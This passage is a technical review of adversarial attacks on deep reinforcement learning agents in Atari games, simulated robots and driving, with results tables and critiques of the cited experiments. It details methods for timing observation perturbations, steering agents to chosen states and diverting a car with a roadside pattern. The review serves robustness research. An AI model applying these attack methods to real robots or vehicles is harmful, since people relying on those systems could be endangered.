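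All of these limits allow the attacker a full-sized push at every step. An attacker whose pushes are limited in total gains less from a long episode. If the squares of all the pushes sum to at most 1, the stable example cannot deviate by more than √(1/(1 − 0.81)) ≈ 2.3 units. The fraction under the root is the simplest case of a controllability gramian, which measures how far an input can move a system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) treats the disturbance as the input and relates a larger gramian to greater vulnerability to disturbances of fixed energy.

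### Chaotic systems

In some controlled systems, a small deviation grows instead of shrinking. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures the rate of change: the gap between two runs that start almost identically changes roughly as e^{λt} while it is small. The runs converge if λ is negative, as in the stable example, where λ = ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, and separate if λ is positive. If they separate but stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

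In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured λ for agents trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. In simple tasks such as cart-pole, λ was negative for SAC and TD3 agents, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three were chaotic when they controlled simulated walking and running robots. Without control, λ was zero in every task, so the chaos came from the combination of the trained policy and the robot.

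For Dreamer V3 on the task Walker Walk, λ was about 0.16 per step, so a gap doubles every 4.3 steps and the Lyapunov time is about six steps. With an SAC agent on the same task, changing the starting angle of the robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. These experiments changed the robot's true state, but a false observation has a similar effect if it slightly changes one action, because that action puts the robot in a slightly different state.

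In a chaotic system, a brief attack can therefore have lasting effects that the attacker can't choose. With λ = 0.16, an error in an open-loop plan grows about 600-fold in 40 steps and nine-million-fold in 100, unless it first reaches the largest size the system allows. An attacker can't plan precisely enough to put the robot in a particular pose at step 100. Merely disturbing the robot may not require such precision, although a different path isn't necessarily worse.

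Closed-loop steering is less sensitive to chaos. With λ = 0.16, an error grows by only 17% per step. If the available false observations can change the action enough to correct this, the attacker can keep the victim near a chosen path. Chaos might even help, because small changes can have large effects later. Young and Pugeault suggest that an attacker could repeatedly nudge the agent towards the paths with the lowest reward, but when they perturbed observations throughout an episode, they used random noise instead.

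The degree of chaos depends on the policy as well as the robot. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) fine-tuned SAC agents with a reward for staying close to one successful trajectory. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, this reduced λ from 0.19 to 0.003, so a gap took about 200 steps to double instead of under four. The agent's score on the original task rose slightly, from 920 to 940. But a low λ doesn't always mean good control. PPO agents had a λ of only about 0.01 on the humanoid tasks, yet scored below 100 out of a possible 1,000.

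### A bound that gives early steps more weight

Yamabe and colleagues approach the question of time from the defender's side. Their Theorem 6.1 limits how much an attacker can gain from any attack ν on a victim with policy π:

[(J(π∘ν) − J(π)) / (√2 R̄)]² ≤ Σₜ γᵗ/(1−γ) · E_{s∼dₜ}[D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π∘ν(·|s))],

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The symbols mean the following:

- J(π) is the attacker's expected discounted reward when the victim acts normally, and J(π∘ν) is the same quantity under attack.
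- R̄ is the largest size that this reward can have at one step.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.
- dₜ is the distribution of the victim's state at step t when there is no attack, and E averages over it.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π∘ν(a|s)]. It measures how much the attack changes the victim's action probabilities in state s, and is zero if they stay the same.

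The proof treats J as a discounted average per step, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. If J is instead the total itself, the printed factor 1/(1−γ) is too small, but 1/(1−γ)² is enough.

The theorem counts later rewards for less. With γ = 0.99, the weight γᵗ falls from 1 at the first step to 0.67 at step 40 and 0.007 at step 500. The 0.67 is a weight on reward and not a probability of success, although it equals the chance of 40 correct actions when q = 0.99. Yamabe and colleagues conclude that the victim's sensitivity early in an episode matters most, and they base a defence on this. But an attacker who wants a vehicle at a certain place at step 500 has no reason to discount that outcome to almost nothing.

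A better argument for the importance of early steps doesn't involve discounting. The proof builds on a theorem from *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) about an agent that imitates an expert for H steps. The theorem bounds the difference between the states that the two visit, and step t has a weight of (H − t)/H in that bound. In a 40-step episode, the first step has a weight of 1, the middle step 0.5 and the last step 0.025. The weights fall because a difference in behaviour can affect every state that follows it, and later steps have fewer states after them.

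How much an early deviation matters depends on the system. In the stable example, a push at the last step counts fully towards the final deviation, while an equal push 20 steps earlier contributes only 12% as much, so an attacker who cares about the final state should concentrate on the late steps. In cart-pole, if the pole falls early, the agent loses nearly all its reward. In a chaotic system, an early deviation grows faster than discounting reduces its weight whenever the exponent λ exceeds −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The exponent for Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk was sixteen times that.

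The theorem also gives only an upper bound. A small weight limits how much a late change in behaviour can add to the attacker's discounted reward, but does not mean that late changes are hard to cause. The bound is also loose. For a DQN, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the attack changes one action on the victim's normal path, so the bound no longer limits anything. Even for a victim with a stochastic policy, the bound is often too high to matter. If the attacker's reward lies between 0 and R̄, the average gain cannot exceed R̄. With γ = 0.99 and the same divergence at every step, the printed bound is tighter than this only if that divergence is below 0.00005. For a victim that picks between two actions with equal probability, that threshold corresponds to shifting the probabilities by half a percentage point.

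## Experiments that try to lower the agent's reward

Researchers measure an untargeted attack by comparing the same trained agent's scores with and without it. Huang and colleagues did this in 2017 with four Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. Their agents learned with DQN, A3C or TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a forerunner of PPO. For each combination of game and training method, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Each score was an average over ten plays of the game.

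The experiments used FGSM to perturb every frame, computing each perturbation independently. Perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the agent's score by half or more. Agents trained with all three methods were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were generally the most vulnerable.

Scores fell most when the attacker concentrated the same total change on a few pixels instead of spreading it evenly. With 28,224 input numbers, an average change of 0.001 adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In most games, these perturbations worked almost as well when Huang and colleagues computed them on an agent trained with a different algorithm from the target's.

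### Attacking fewer frames

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, studied how often an attacker has to intervene. Their victim was an A3C agent playing Pong, and they used FGSM with an ε of 0.001. They compared three schedules:

- Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the rest alone had little effect.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame, and reusing it on the nine frames in between, worked as well as computing one for every frame.
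- Perturbing a frame only when the agent's critic estimated a future reward above 1.4 worked very well.

The first and third schedules perturbed almost the same number of frames per game, 125 and 120 on average, so the difference came from timing. The first schedule probably failed because a paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame has nine frames to recover.

The critic's estimate is still a crude guide to when to perturb, because it is high when the agent expects to score soon, whether or not its next action matters. For example, if the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will win the point whatever it does, so a perturbation is wasted.

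The success of the second schedule suggests that a perturbation can keep working as the picture changes. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) extends this idea to universal perturbations, which an attacker computes in advance and adds to any observation. They worked in games and against PPO agents controlling simulated walking robots. One competing attack needed so much computation per step that its perturbations would not have been ready in time for the next observations.

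### The strategically timed attack

Lin and colleagues treated timing as an optimisation problem. In an episode of L steps, the attacker decides whether to perturb each step (bₜ = 1) or leave it alone (bₜ = 0), and which perturbation to use. The aim is to minimise the victim's expected total reward while perturbing no more than Γ steps:

minimise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L], subject to Σ bₜ ≤ Γ.

There are 2^L ways to choose which of L steps to attack, and each choice affects what the victim sees later. Finding the best choice exactly is impractical, so Lin and colleagues use one rule to decide when to attack and another to decide how.

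The rule for when to attack depends on the preference gap, the difference between the victim's highest and lowest action probabilities:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker perturbs the observation if c(s) is at least a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer attacks. A DQN has no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues compute them from its Q-values with the softmax function, which divides e^{Q(s,a)} for each action by the sum of e^{Q(s,a)} over all actions.

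The second rule is to make the victim's least preferred action its most preferred one. Lin and colleagues search for a perturbation with the Carlini–Wagner method, an optimiser that looks for the smallest change with the desired effect. In their Pong example, the ball is close to the paddle at step 84 and the victim strongly prefers to move up. A perturbation makes it move down and miss the ball. At step 25 the ball is far away, the gap between the most and least preferred actions is small, and a perturbation does not lower the victim's reward.

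They tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in five games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each agent, they tried different values of β and found the lowest share of steps at which the attack reduced the score as much as attacking every step did. This share averaged 25%.

An attacker doesn't know the right β in advance, and a bad choice can weaken the attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the timed attack with FGSM applied to every frame in six Atari games, and the timed attack did less damage in all of them. In Chopper Command, which Lin and colleagues had also used, it left agents with about 30% of their normal score, while FGSM left them with about 12%. He and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of finding critical states. The timed attack also perturbs fewer frames, so the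 comparison doesn't show which attack does more damage per perturbation.

### When the preference gap is a poor guide

Lin and colleagues reason that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action only when its choice matters. For an A3C agent, however, the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities measures how sure the agent is, not how much reward it could lose. If the agent has learned to always take the slightly better of two actions, the gap is close to 1 even though the other action would barely reduce its reward.

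For a DQN, the preference gap depends on both the estimated rewards and the number of good actions. If five of six actions have a Q-value of 1 and the sixth has a Q-value of −1, the gap is 0.17. If one action has a Q-value of 1 and the other five have −1, the gap is 0.52. The worst action costs the victim 2 points in both cases, but an attacker with a β of 0.3 would attack only in the second. The rule can therefore miss situations with a single disastrous action, which are ideal for an attacker who can choose the victim's action.

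Duplicate actions cause another problem. Kos and Song found that the six actions in Pong have only three different effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. If an A3C agent divides its probability equally between two actions that both move the paddle up, neither probability can exceed 0.5, so the gap can't either, even when the agent is certain that it has to move up. If the agent has learned to use only one of the two, the other may be its least preferred action, and the attack would then replace one "up" action with the other.

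The gap also doesn't measure how mistakes add up. One wrong move while the ball is far away does no harm, because the paddle can return in time, but a long series of them may leave the paddle too far away to do so. An attacker who can change the action at the last moment doesn't need such a series. But a large gap may mean the action is hard to change, since the perturbation has to overcome a stronger preference. With a small perturbation budget, an attacker may do better by perturbing many early steps that the rule would skip.

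### Attacks on simulated robots

Qiaoben and colleagues compared a wider range of attacks on PPO agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents controlled four simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. All of them earn reward mainly by moving forward. Besides random noise, the attacks included:

- MAD (maximal action difference), which moves the victim's action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values.
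- The critic attack, based on the method of Pattanaik and colleagues, which uses the victim's own value estimates to find bad actions.
- Robust Sarsa, which does the same with a separate value estimate, trained to remain accurate when observations change slightly.
- SA-RL, which trains a second neural network to produce the perturbations.
- Their own two-stage attack, which trains a policy to perform as badly as possible and then pushes the victim towards it.

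The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5861 ± 610 | 3290 ± 397 | 4491 ± 675 | 7102 ± 121 |
| Random noise | 5528 ± 610 | 2850 ± 798 | 4275 ± 871 | 5336 ± 1574 |
| Critic | 5071 ± 971 | 2090 ± 1026 | 4131 ± 639 | 5584 ± 879 |
| MAD | 1648 ± 821 | 1869 ± 686 | 902 ± 476 | 1799 ± 1015 |
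| Robust Sarsa | 413 ± 248 | 2808 ± 871 | 1299 ± 307 | 339 ± 527 |
| SA-RL | −493 ± 40 | 637 ± 3 | 880 ± 36 | −658 ± 288 |
| Two-stage | −841 ± 495 | 112 ± 149 | −30 ± 7 | −315 ± 55 |

The two attacks that plan for long-term reward, SA-RL and the two-stage attack, lowered the average reward most on every robot. On Walker2d, however, SA-RL did hardly better than MAD, which considers only the current step. The two-stage attack lowered the reward there to −30 with the same budget, so SA-RL had not found the strongest attack, and the two-stage attack may not have either.

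Qiaoben and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are much stronger than untargeted ones, but their table doesn't support this for all targeted attacks. They count the critic attack and Robust Sarsa as targeted, but MAD, an untargeted attack, beats both of them on Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the critic attack is barely stronger than random noise. The two-stage attack differs from the other targeted attacks in its choice of target, a policy that takes into account what happens after the current step.

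They also attacked agents in four Atari games, averaging each result over five episodes. Against DQN agents, the two-stage attack with ten PGD steps reduced the average reward from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 7 in BeamRider. The best untargeted attacks reduced it to 210, 80 and 189, respectively. The methods could not be ranked on Pong because several reached the minimum of −21.

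The two-stage attack's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. It left PPO agents in Space Invaders with 166 points and MAD left them with 172, a difference much smaller than the spread between episodes. With a single FGSM step instead of PGD, the two-stage attack left the BeamRider DQN with 308 points, while an untargeted FGSM attack left it with 189. As the theory suggested, a targeted attack can do worse than an untargeted one, even with a good target, if its perturbations are too weak to reach that target.

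### Learned attackers: SA-RL and PA-AD

SA-RL comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), by several of the researchers who defined the state-adversarial decision process. It trains a network to solve the attacker's own learning problem. The network receives the true state and outputs a change, within the budget, to every number in the victim's observation. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. PPO trains the attacking network while the victim's weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradient.

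This method is practical for robots with short observations, but much harder to train on Pong's large images. The PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director) attack by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem by using the victim's gradient.

Sun et al. proved that this attack is the strongest if the director and actor are perfect. Experiments by He et al. show how far a trained version can fall short. The table gives the average scores of PPO agents in five of the six games He et al. used, when the attacker knew the victim's network. AAT is He et al.'s own attack.

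| Game | No attack | FGSM on every frame | Timed attack | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 427 | 41 | 44 | 66 | 7 |
| Pong | 21 | −19.6 | −14.7 | −10.1 | −19.9 |
| Chopper Command | 3,843 | 469 | 1,240 | 579 | 418 |
| Seaquest | 2,108 | 74 | 257 | 25 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,653 | 149 | 219 | 90 | 61 |

PA-AD lowered the agent's reward more than FGSM did in Seaquest and Space Invaders but less in the other three games. A perfect version of PA-AD would lower reward at least as much as FGSM under the same budget, since it could make the agent take the same actions. The weaker results therefore come from imperfect training or imperfect perturbations, and the theory does not predict their size.

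### Attacking the whole action distribution

Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 try to use the budget better in different ways. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025), Duan, Zhang and colleagues consider robots that choose their actions at random from a continuous range. A common form of PGD samples one action from the victim's policy and pushes the victim away from it, but the victim may then choose a neighbouring action that works just as well.

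Their attack, DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent), moves the whole distribution of actions instead. It measures the difference between the victim's normal policy and its policy under attack with the Bhattacharyya distance:

−ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ) π(a|s)) da.

The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. When there are only a few possible actions, a sum replaces the integral. For example, if a victim normally moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, and an attack changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap is √0.18 + √0.08 ≈ 0.71 and the distance is about 0.35. The distance is at its minimum at the true observation, where its gradient is zero, so DAPGD starts with a tiny random change to the observation and then takes 50 or 100 PGD steps.

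Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on TRPO agents that steered a simulated racing car. The car had to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The average rewards, over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments, were:

| Task | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | TPGD, best result | DAPGD, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
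| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

DAPGD reportedly reduced the reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best competing attack. Most of this difference comes from the Button task, where the reduction was 45% larger. The reduction was 6% larger in Goal and 5% larger in Circle, and in Goal the difference was smaller than the variation between experiments.

DAPGD's strongest competitor, TPGD, also compares whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Circle, both methods did far more damage than PGD on sampled actions. This supports attacking the distribution, but the choice of distance seems to matter less. MAD had already maximised the divergence between action distributions in 2020, before DAPGD.

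### Choosing what to falsify

DAPGD still treats every part of the observation alike, which can waste the perturbation budget. The four-wheeled robot described earlier recovered from an evenly spread perturbation but not from one concentrated in front of it. Zhang and colleagues used that example to motivate STAR, an attack that learns which parts of an observation to falsify in each state.

STAR uses the victim's gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each number in the observation. A second network, called a mask, sets the size of each change. The mask is trained by reinforcement learning with the victim's reward reversed, so it can account for later consequences. Unlike the strategically timed attack, which selects when to perturb the observation, STAR perturbs it at every step and mainly selects which parts to change.

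Zhang and colleagues tested the STAR attack on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, whose controllers receive 34 numbers describing the body and joints. Over 20 episodes per attack, STAR reduced Aliengo's average reward by 34% and ANYmal's by 45%, compared with 28% and 38% for the best competing attack. STAR concentrated its changes on the values for the body's orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, possibly in step with the robot's gait.

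The attack increased ANYmal's falls from one per 40 seconds of walking to one per 1.3 seconds. The best competing attack caused one fall per 1.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report the fall rate as the number of falls divided by the number of control steps, which rose from 0.025% to 0.746% at 100 control steps per second.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, and use them to justify STAR's design. Both conditions contain the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after an attack. The necessary condition therefore always holds, while the sufficient condition holds only if the attack leaves the victim's policy unchanged. Neither condition can justify the design, so the case for STAR has to rest on the experiments.

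### Linking perturbations over time

He and colleagues' attack, AAT (advantage-based adversarial transformer), chooses each perturbation with the help of a record of earlier ones. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The method has three stages:

1. The attacker records 40,000 episodes of other attacks on the victim, including FGSM, the timed attack and random noise.
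2. A network estimates each perturbation's advantage, which is how much more it helps the attacker than is typical in the same situation. The transformer learns to produce perturbations from the preceding states, actions and perturbations, together with this advantage.
3. During the attack, the transformer receives a prediction of the highest advantage available and produces a perturbation to match it.

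The transformer processes the past at three scales, covering the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. He and colleagues argue that this coordinates the perturbations, whereas attacks such as PA-AD are limited by using only the current state.

AAT had the lowest average in every row of the table above, though its advantage over FGSM was small in Pong and Chopper Command. The explanation that AAT benefits from using the history is less convincing. If the victim has no memory beyond its current input and the attacker sees the full state, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal rule that depends only on the current state. A perfect attacker therefore wouldn't need the history. The history can still help if the last four screens don't reveal everything about the game, or if it makes a good attack easier to learn.

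AAT also depends on having good attacks to learn from. When He and colleagues trained it on episodes in which earlier attacks had cut the score by more than 80%, it reduced a Qbert DQN's score from 17,891 to 237. When they trained it on random perturbations that had cut the score by at most half, the DQN still scored 5,021. AAT therefore improves on known attacks more than it discovers new ones. Once trained, it takes 1.6 milliseconds per Pong frame, compared with 5.3 for FGSM in the same tests.

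### What a score leaves out

All of these experiments measure how much reward the victim loses, which shows little about what the victim did. A Pong agent that loses 21–0 may have kept its paddle at the top or bottom, or moved it back and forth at the wrong times. When Walker2d's reward fell below zero, Qiaoben and colleagues inferred that the robot had moved in the opposite direction, but an average of −30 doesn't show how far the robot moved or when it fell.

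In a football simulator, He and colleagues observed that FGSM and the timed attack often made the player with the ball lose control of it, while AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent. Both behaviours reduce the team's reward.

The spread of rewards is a limited measure of how predictable an attack is. On Walker2d, MAD and SA-RL produced almost the same average reward, but MAD's standard deviation was 476 and SA-RL's was 36, so an attacker using SA-RL could predict the victim's score much more accurately. On Hopper, SA-RL's standard deviation was 3, compared with 397 without an attack. Since Hopper earns reward by moving forward, the attacked episodes were probably very similar.

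However, an attack can produce a narrow spread of rewards without precise control. If it makes a robot fall almost immediately, every episode ends before the rewards can diverge. An attack can also widen the spread. ANYmal's reward was 1.141 in every undisturbed episode, to three decimal places, but under STAR it averaged 0.714 with a standard deviation of 0.061.

Zhang and colleagues designed STAR to scatter the victim across many different states, but they measured only reward, speed and falls. These measurements can't confirm the scattering, because a robot that always falls the same way may score as badly as one that falls in many different ways. Confirming it would require a record of the states the robot reaches. Testing whether the attacker could have predicted those states would also require the attacker's prediction from before the episode.

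## Experiments that lure the agent to a chosen state

In 2017, Lin and colleagues used the enchanting attack to test whether an attacker can steer a victim to a destination chosen in advance.

### How the enchanting attack works

To plan a sequence of actions towards a target screen H steps away, the attacker must predict which screen the actions will produce. Lin and colleagues train a video-prediction network M to do this. It takes the current screen s and a sequence of actions A and outputs the predicted screen M(s, A). M models the game and uses no information about the victim. The attacker needs the victim's network only to compute the perturbations.

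In Pong, with six joystick actions, there are 6⁴⁰ ≈ 10³¹ possible plans of 40 steps. Lin and colleagues search them with the cross-entropy method, which samples plans at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of actions and uses M to predict where each one leads.
2. The attacker ranks the sequences by the Euclidean distance between the predicted screen and the target, and keeps the best 400.
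3. The attacker counts how often each action occurs at each position in these 400 sequences, and uses the shares as probabilities for the next round of sampling. If 300 of the 400 begin by moving up, the new sequences begin by moving up with probability 0.75.
4. After five rounds, the attacker chooses the sequence with the predicted screen closest to the target.
5. The attacker computes an action-targeted perturbation for the first action in that sequence, using the Carlini–Wagner method and changing each pixel by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.
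6. The victim acts, the game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the screen that results.

The last step makes this a closed-loop attack. The forecasts get shorter as the deadline approaches, so they should get more accurate. But the attacker makes the earliest choices with the longest forecasts, and some early mistakes can't be undone. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each plan requires 10,000 forecasts, so a 40-step attack requires about 400,000.

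### The test in five Atari games

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in the five games they had used for the strategically timed attack. They let the agent play normally up to one of ten starting points, spaced evenly through an average episode, and saved the game. They then took H random actions and recorded the resulting screen as the target. Finally, they restored the saved game and ran the attack for H steps. An attack succeeded if the final screen was within a set distance of the target.

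Lin and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 steps. For horizons below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert, and less often in Seaquest and Chopper Command. They plotted the success rates but stated only the 70% figure in the text. In their conclusion, they write of luring agents "in 40 steps", but the longest horizon they tested below 40 was 20 steps.

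If each starting point had one target, each success rate is based on ten attacks, so the rates are imprecise. For eight successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%.

### What counted as reaching the target

Choosing targets by random play ensures that some sequence of actions leads to each target. It also makes the targets easier to reach, because random moves mostly cancel out. If a Pong paddle moves up, moves down or stays still with equal probability, it typically ends up only about five moves from its starting point after 40 steps, though it could have travelled much further. The test therefore shows little about whether an attacker could send the paddle to the far end of the screen.

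The measure of success is a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues took the Euclidean distance between the two screens, normalised it by a constant "given by the image resolution", and accepted anything up to 1. They don't specify the constant, and the result depends heavily on it. For a single screen of 84 × 84 pixels, the possibilities include:

| Pixel values | Distance divided by | What the tolerance allows |
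|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84, the width of the screen | Any two screens count as the same |
| 0 to 255 | 7,056, the number of pixels | 765 pixels, or 11% of the screen, may change from black to white |
| 0 to 255 | 84, the width of the screen | A single pixel that is off by 85 grey levels is too much |

They can't have used the first version, because some attacks failed. Under the second, an attack would count as a success even if the ball and both paddles in Pong were all in the wrong place, since together they cover far fewer than 765 pixels. Under the third, a ball one pixel out of place could turn a success into a failure, so a success rate above 70% would be evidence of very fine control.

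Lin and colleagues report no comparison with an unattacked agent, so it isn't clear how much of the 70% is due to the attack. With a horizon of one step, the target differs from the screen the victim would have reached anyway only by the effect of a single joystick action, so an attacker who did nothing might often succeed. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle also move in much the same way for several steps whatever the victim does.

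### Bad forecasts and stubborn victims

An enchanting attack can fail because the plan was wrong or because the victim didn't follow it. Lin and colleagues blame the plan for the weak results in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several randomly moving enemies made the video predictions less accurate.

This is plausible, but they measured only whether the whole attack succeeded. They could separate the causes by also measuring the action success rate, which is the share of steps at which the victim took the planned action, and how often the planner reaches the target when it controls the joystick directly. If the planner succeeded half the time on its own and the full attack succeeded almost as often, better perturbations would barely help.

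Random enemies also make the test unfair. The target screen shows the enemies in particular places, but the attacker cannot control where they go. If the enemies move differently after the game is restored, even the original sequence of actions may not reproduce the target. A fairer test would compare only what the victim can influence, such as its own position.

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) removed forecasting errors by giving the attacker the exact rules of the environment. The victims are DQN agents in environments small enough for a computer to work through every reachable state. Each observation is a short list of whole numbers. In the main example, a taxi with ten units of fuel has to complete two jobs, and its observation includes its position, its fuel level and whether it has a passenger.

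The attacker's target is a statement about the taxi's path, such as "the taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board", instead of a single state. Such statements can also specify an order of events or a deadline. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete model, determines how likely the statement is to come true.

Gross and colleagues choose one number in the observation and list every false value the budget allows. For each state, they record which actions the victim takes in response to these values. This is the action set described earlier, restricted to changes in one number. The model checker then picks the action in each state that makes the target most likely overall, which gives the best possible attack on that number.

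They compared this optimum with two simpler attacks. One applies FGSM to the chosen number in every state, and the other to the whole observation. Neither pushes the victim towards a particular action, so in the first attack the target affects only which number the attacker falsifies. The table shows how much each attack raised the probability of the target.

| Target | Falsified number and budget | Optimum | FGSM on that number | FGSM on everything |
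|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives a passenger around forever after its first job | "Done" marker, 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives around forever without a passenger after its first job | "Done" marker, 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | Obstacle's position, 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
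| Power grid has a blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable power, 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

FGSM on the whole observation can beat the optimum, as it does for the collision and the blackout, because it is allowed to change every number, while the optimum can change only one. It fails when the victim still has to do part of its task correctly. For example, a taxi must pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one on board, and constant disruption prevents the pickup.

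In the first row, one simple attack raised the probability of stranding a passenger by 0.25 and the other did not raise it, but an attacker with the same budget could make it happen every time. In the third row, the calculation proves that no falsification of the "done" marker within the budget can produce the behaviour.

The second row is relevant to the question of time because its target has no deadline. With probability 0.44, the attacker can keep the taxi driving a passenger around for as long as the attack continues. There is no reason for control to weaken once the taxi is in a loop of states where the attacker can always induce the required action. The taxi must be able to refuel on the way, since the target also requires that it never run out of fuel.

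The attacker specifies exactly which events count, but not where the taxi should be when they happen. The method also doesn't extend to Atari screens, because the computer has to store every state the victim could reach under attack and runs out of memory in larger environments.

### Learned models in continuous control

An attacker targeting a robot usually lacks exact rules for how it moves and faces a large number of possible states. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng and colleagues (2020) first learned a model of how the system moves, then used it to find perturbations that would bring the system closer to a chosen failure state. They tested the attack on a simulated cart-pole, fish, walker and humanoid. It lowered performance and drove the agents into unsafe states much more effectively than attacks without a learned model.

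The result supports the idea behind the enchanting attack, that a forecast helps an attacker steer the agent. But an unsafe state is often easy to reach. For a walking robot, many different postures count as a fall, and gravity helps bring the robot down. Knocking a robot over is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker could bring it to a particular pose.

### One pattern for the whole drive

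All the attacks so far require the attacker to alter the victim's observations at every step. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, asked whether a single pattern next to the road could lead a car to a chosen place. The pattern stays the same, but its position in the car's view changes as the car moves.

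The experiment attacked a trained agent in CarRacing, a simple driving simulator seen from above. The pattern was part of the scene and covered a patch of ground 25 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall. It had no physical effect on the car, so it influenced the agent only through what the agent saw.

The attacker collected drives in which random noise altered the agent's actions, including drives that left the road, and trained a network to predict the next view. It was then possible to calculate how a small change to the pattern would affect the agent's actions, the car's path and the final view. The attacker adjusted the pattern 1,000 times to minimise

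Σ ‖oₜ − o_target‖², with t running from 1 to T.

Here oₜ is the view at step t without the pattern, o_target is a picture of the car where the attacker wants it, and T is the horizon, normally 25 steps. The sum covers every step, so the attacker gains by bringing the car to the target early and keeping it there.

Buddareddygari and colleagues tried this on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each time, the car left its normal path and reached the target location, but it didn't match the target's orientation. On the straight road, the target picture showed the car completely off the road to the right, but the attacked car turned right and went only partly off. Over the 25 steps, the agent's reward fell by 18% on the straight road and by 32% in each turn. Random patterns of the same size, the kind of baseline that the Atari experiment lacked, had no effect on the reward on the straight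 road or in the left turn and lowered it by 11% in the right turn.

The experiments also varied the horizon and the limit ε on the pattern's grey values, which run from 0 to 1. The table gives the attacker's loss on the straight road. A lower loss is better for the attacker.

| Limit ε | 15 steps | 25 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
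| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.078 |

With the two stronger patterns, the attack got better from 15 to 25 steps and slightly worse from 25 to 30. Buddareddygari and colleagues found that the car drove past the pattern between steps 25 and 30, so the pattern went out of view. The horizon of this attack therefore depends mostly on how long the pattern stays in view, and an attacker who wants control for longer needs a larger pattern, a slower car or a second pattern further along.

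With the weaker patterns, the loss kept falling up to 30 steps, but the patterns gave little control over the agent. At an ε of 0.1, the pattern changed the agent's actions no more than a random one did.

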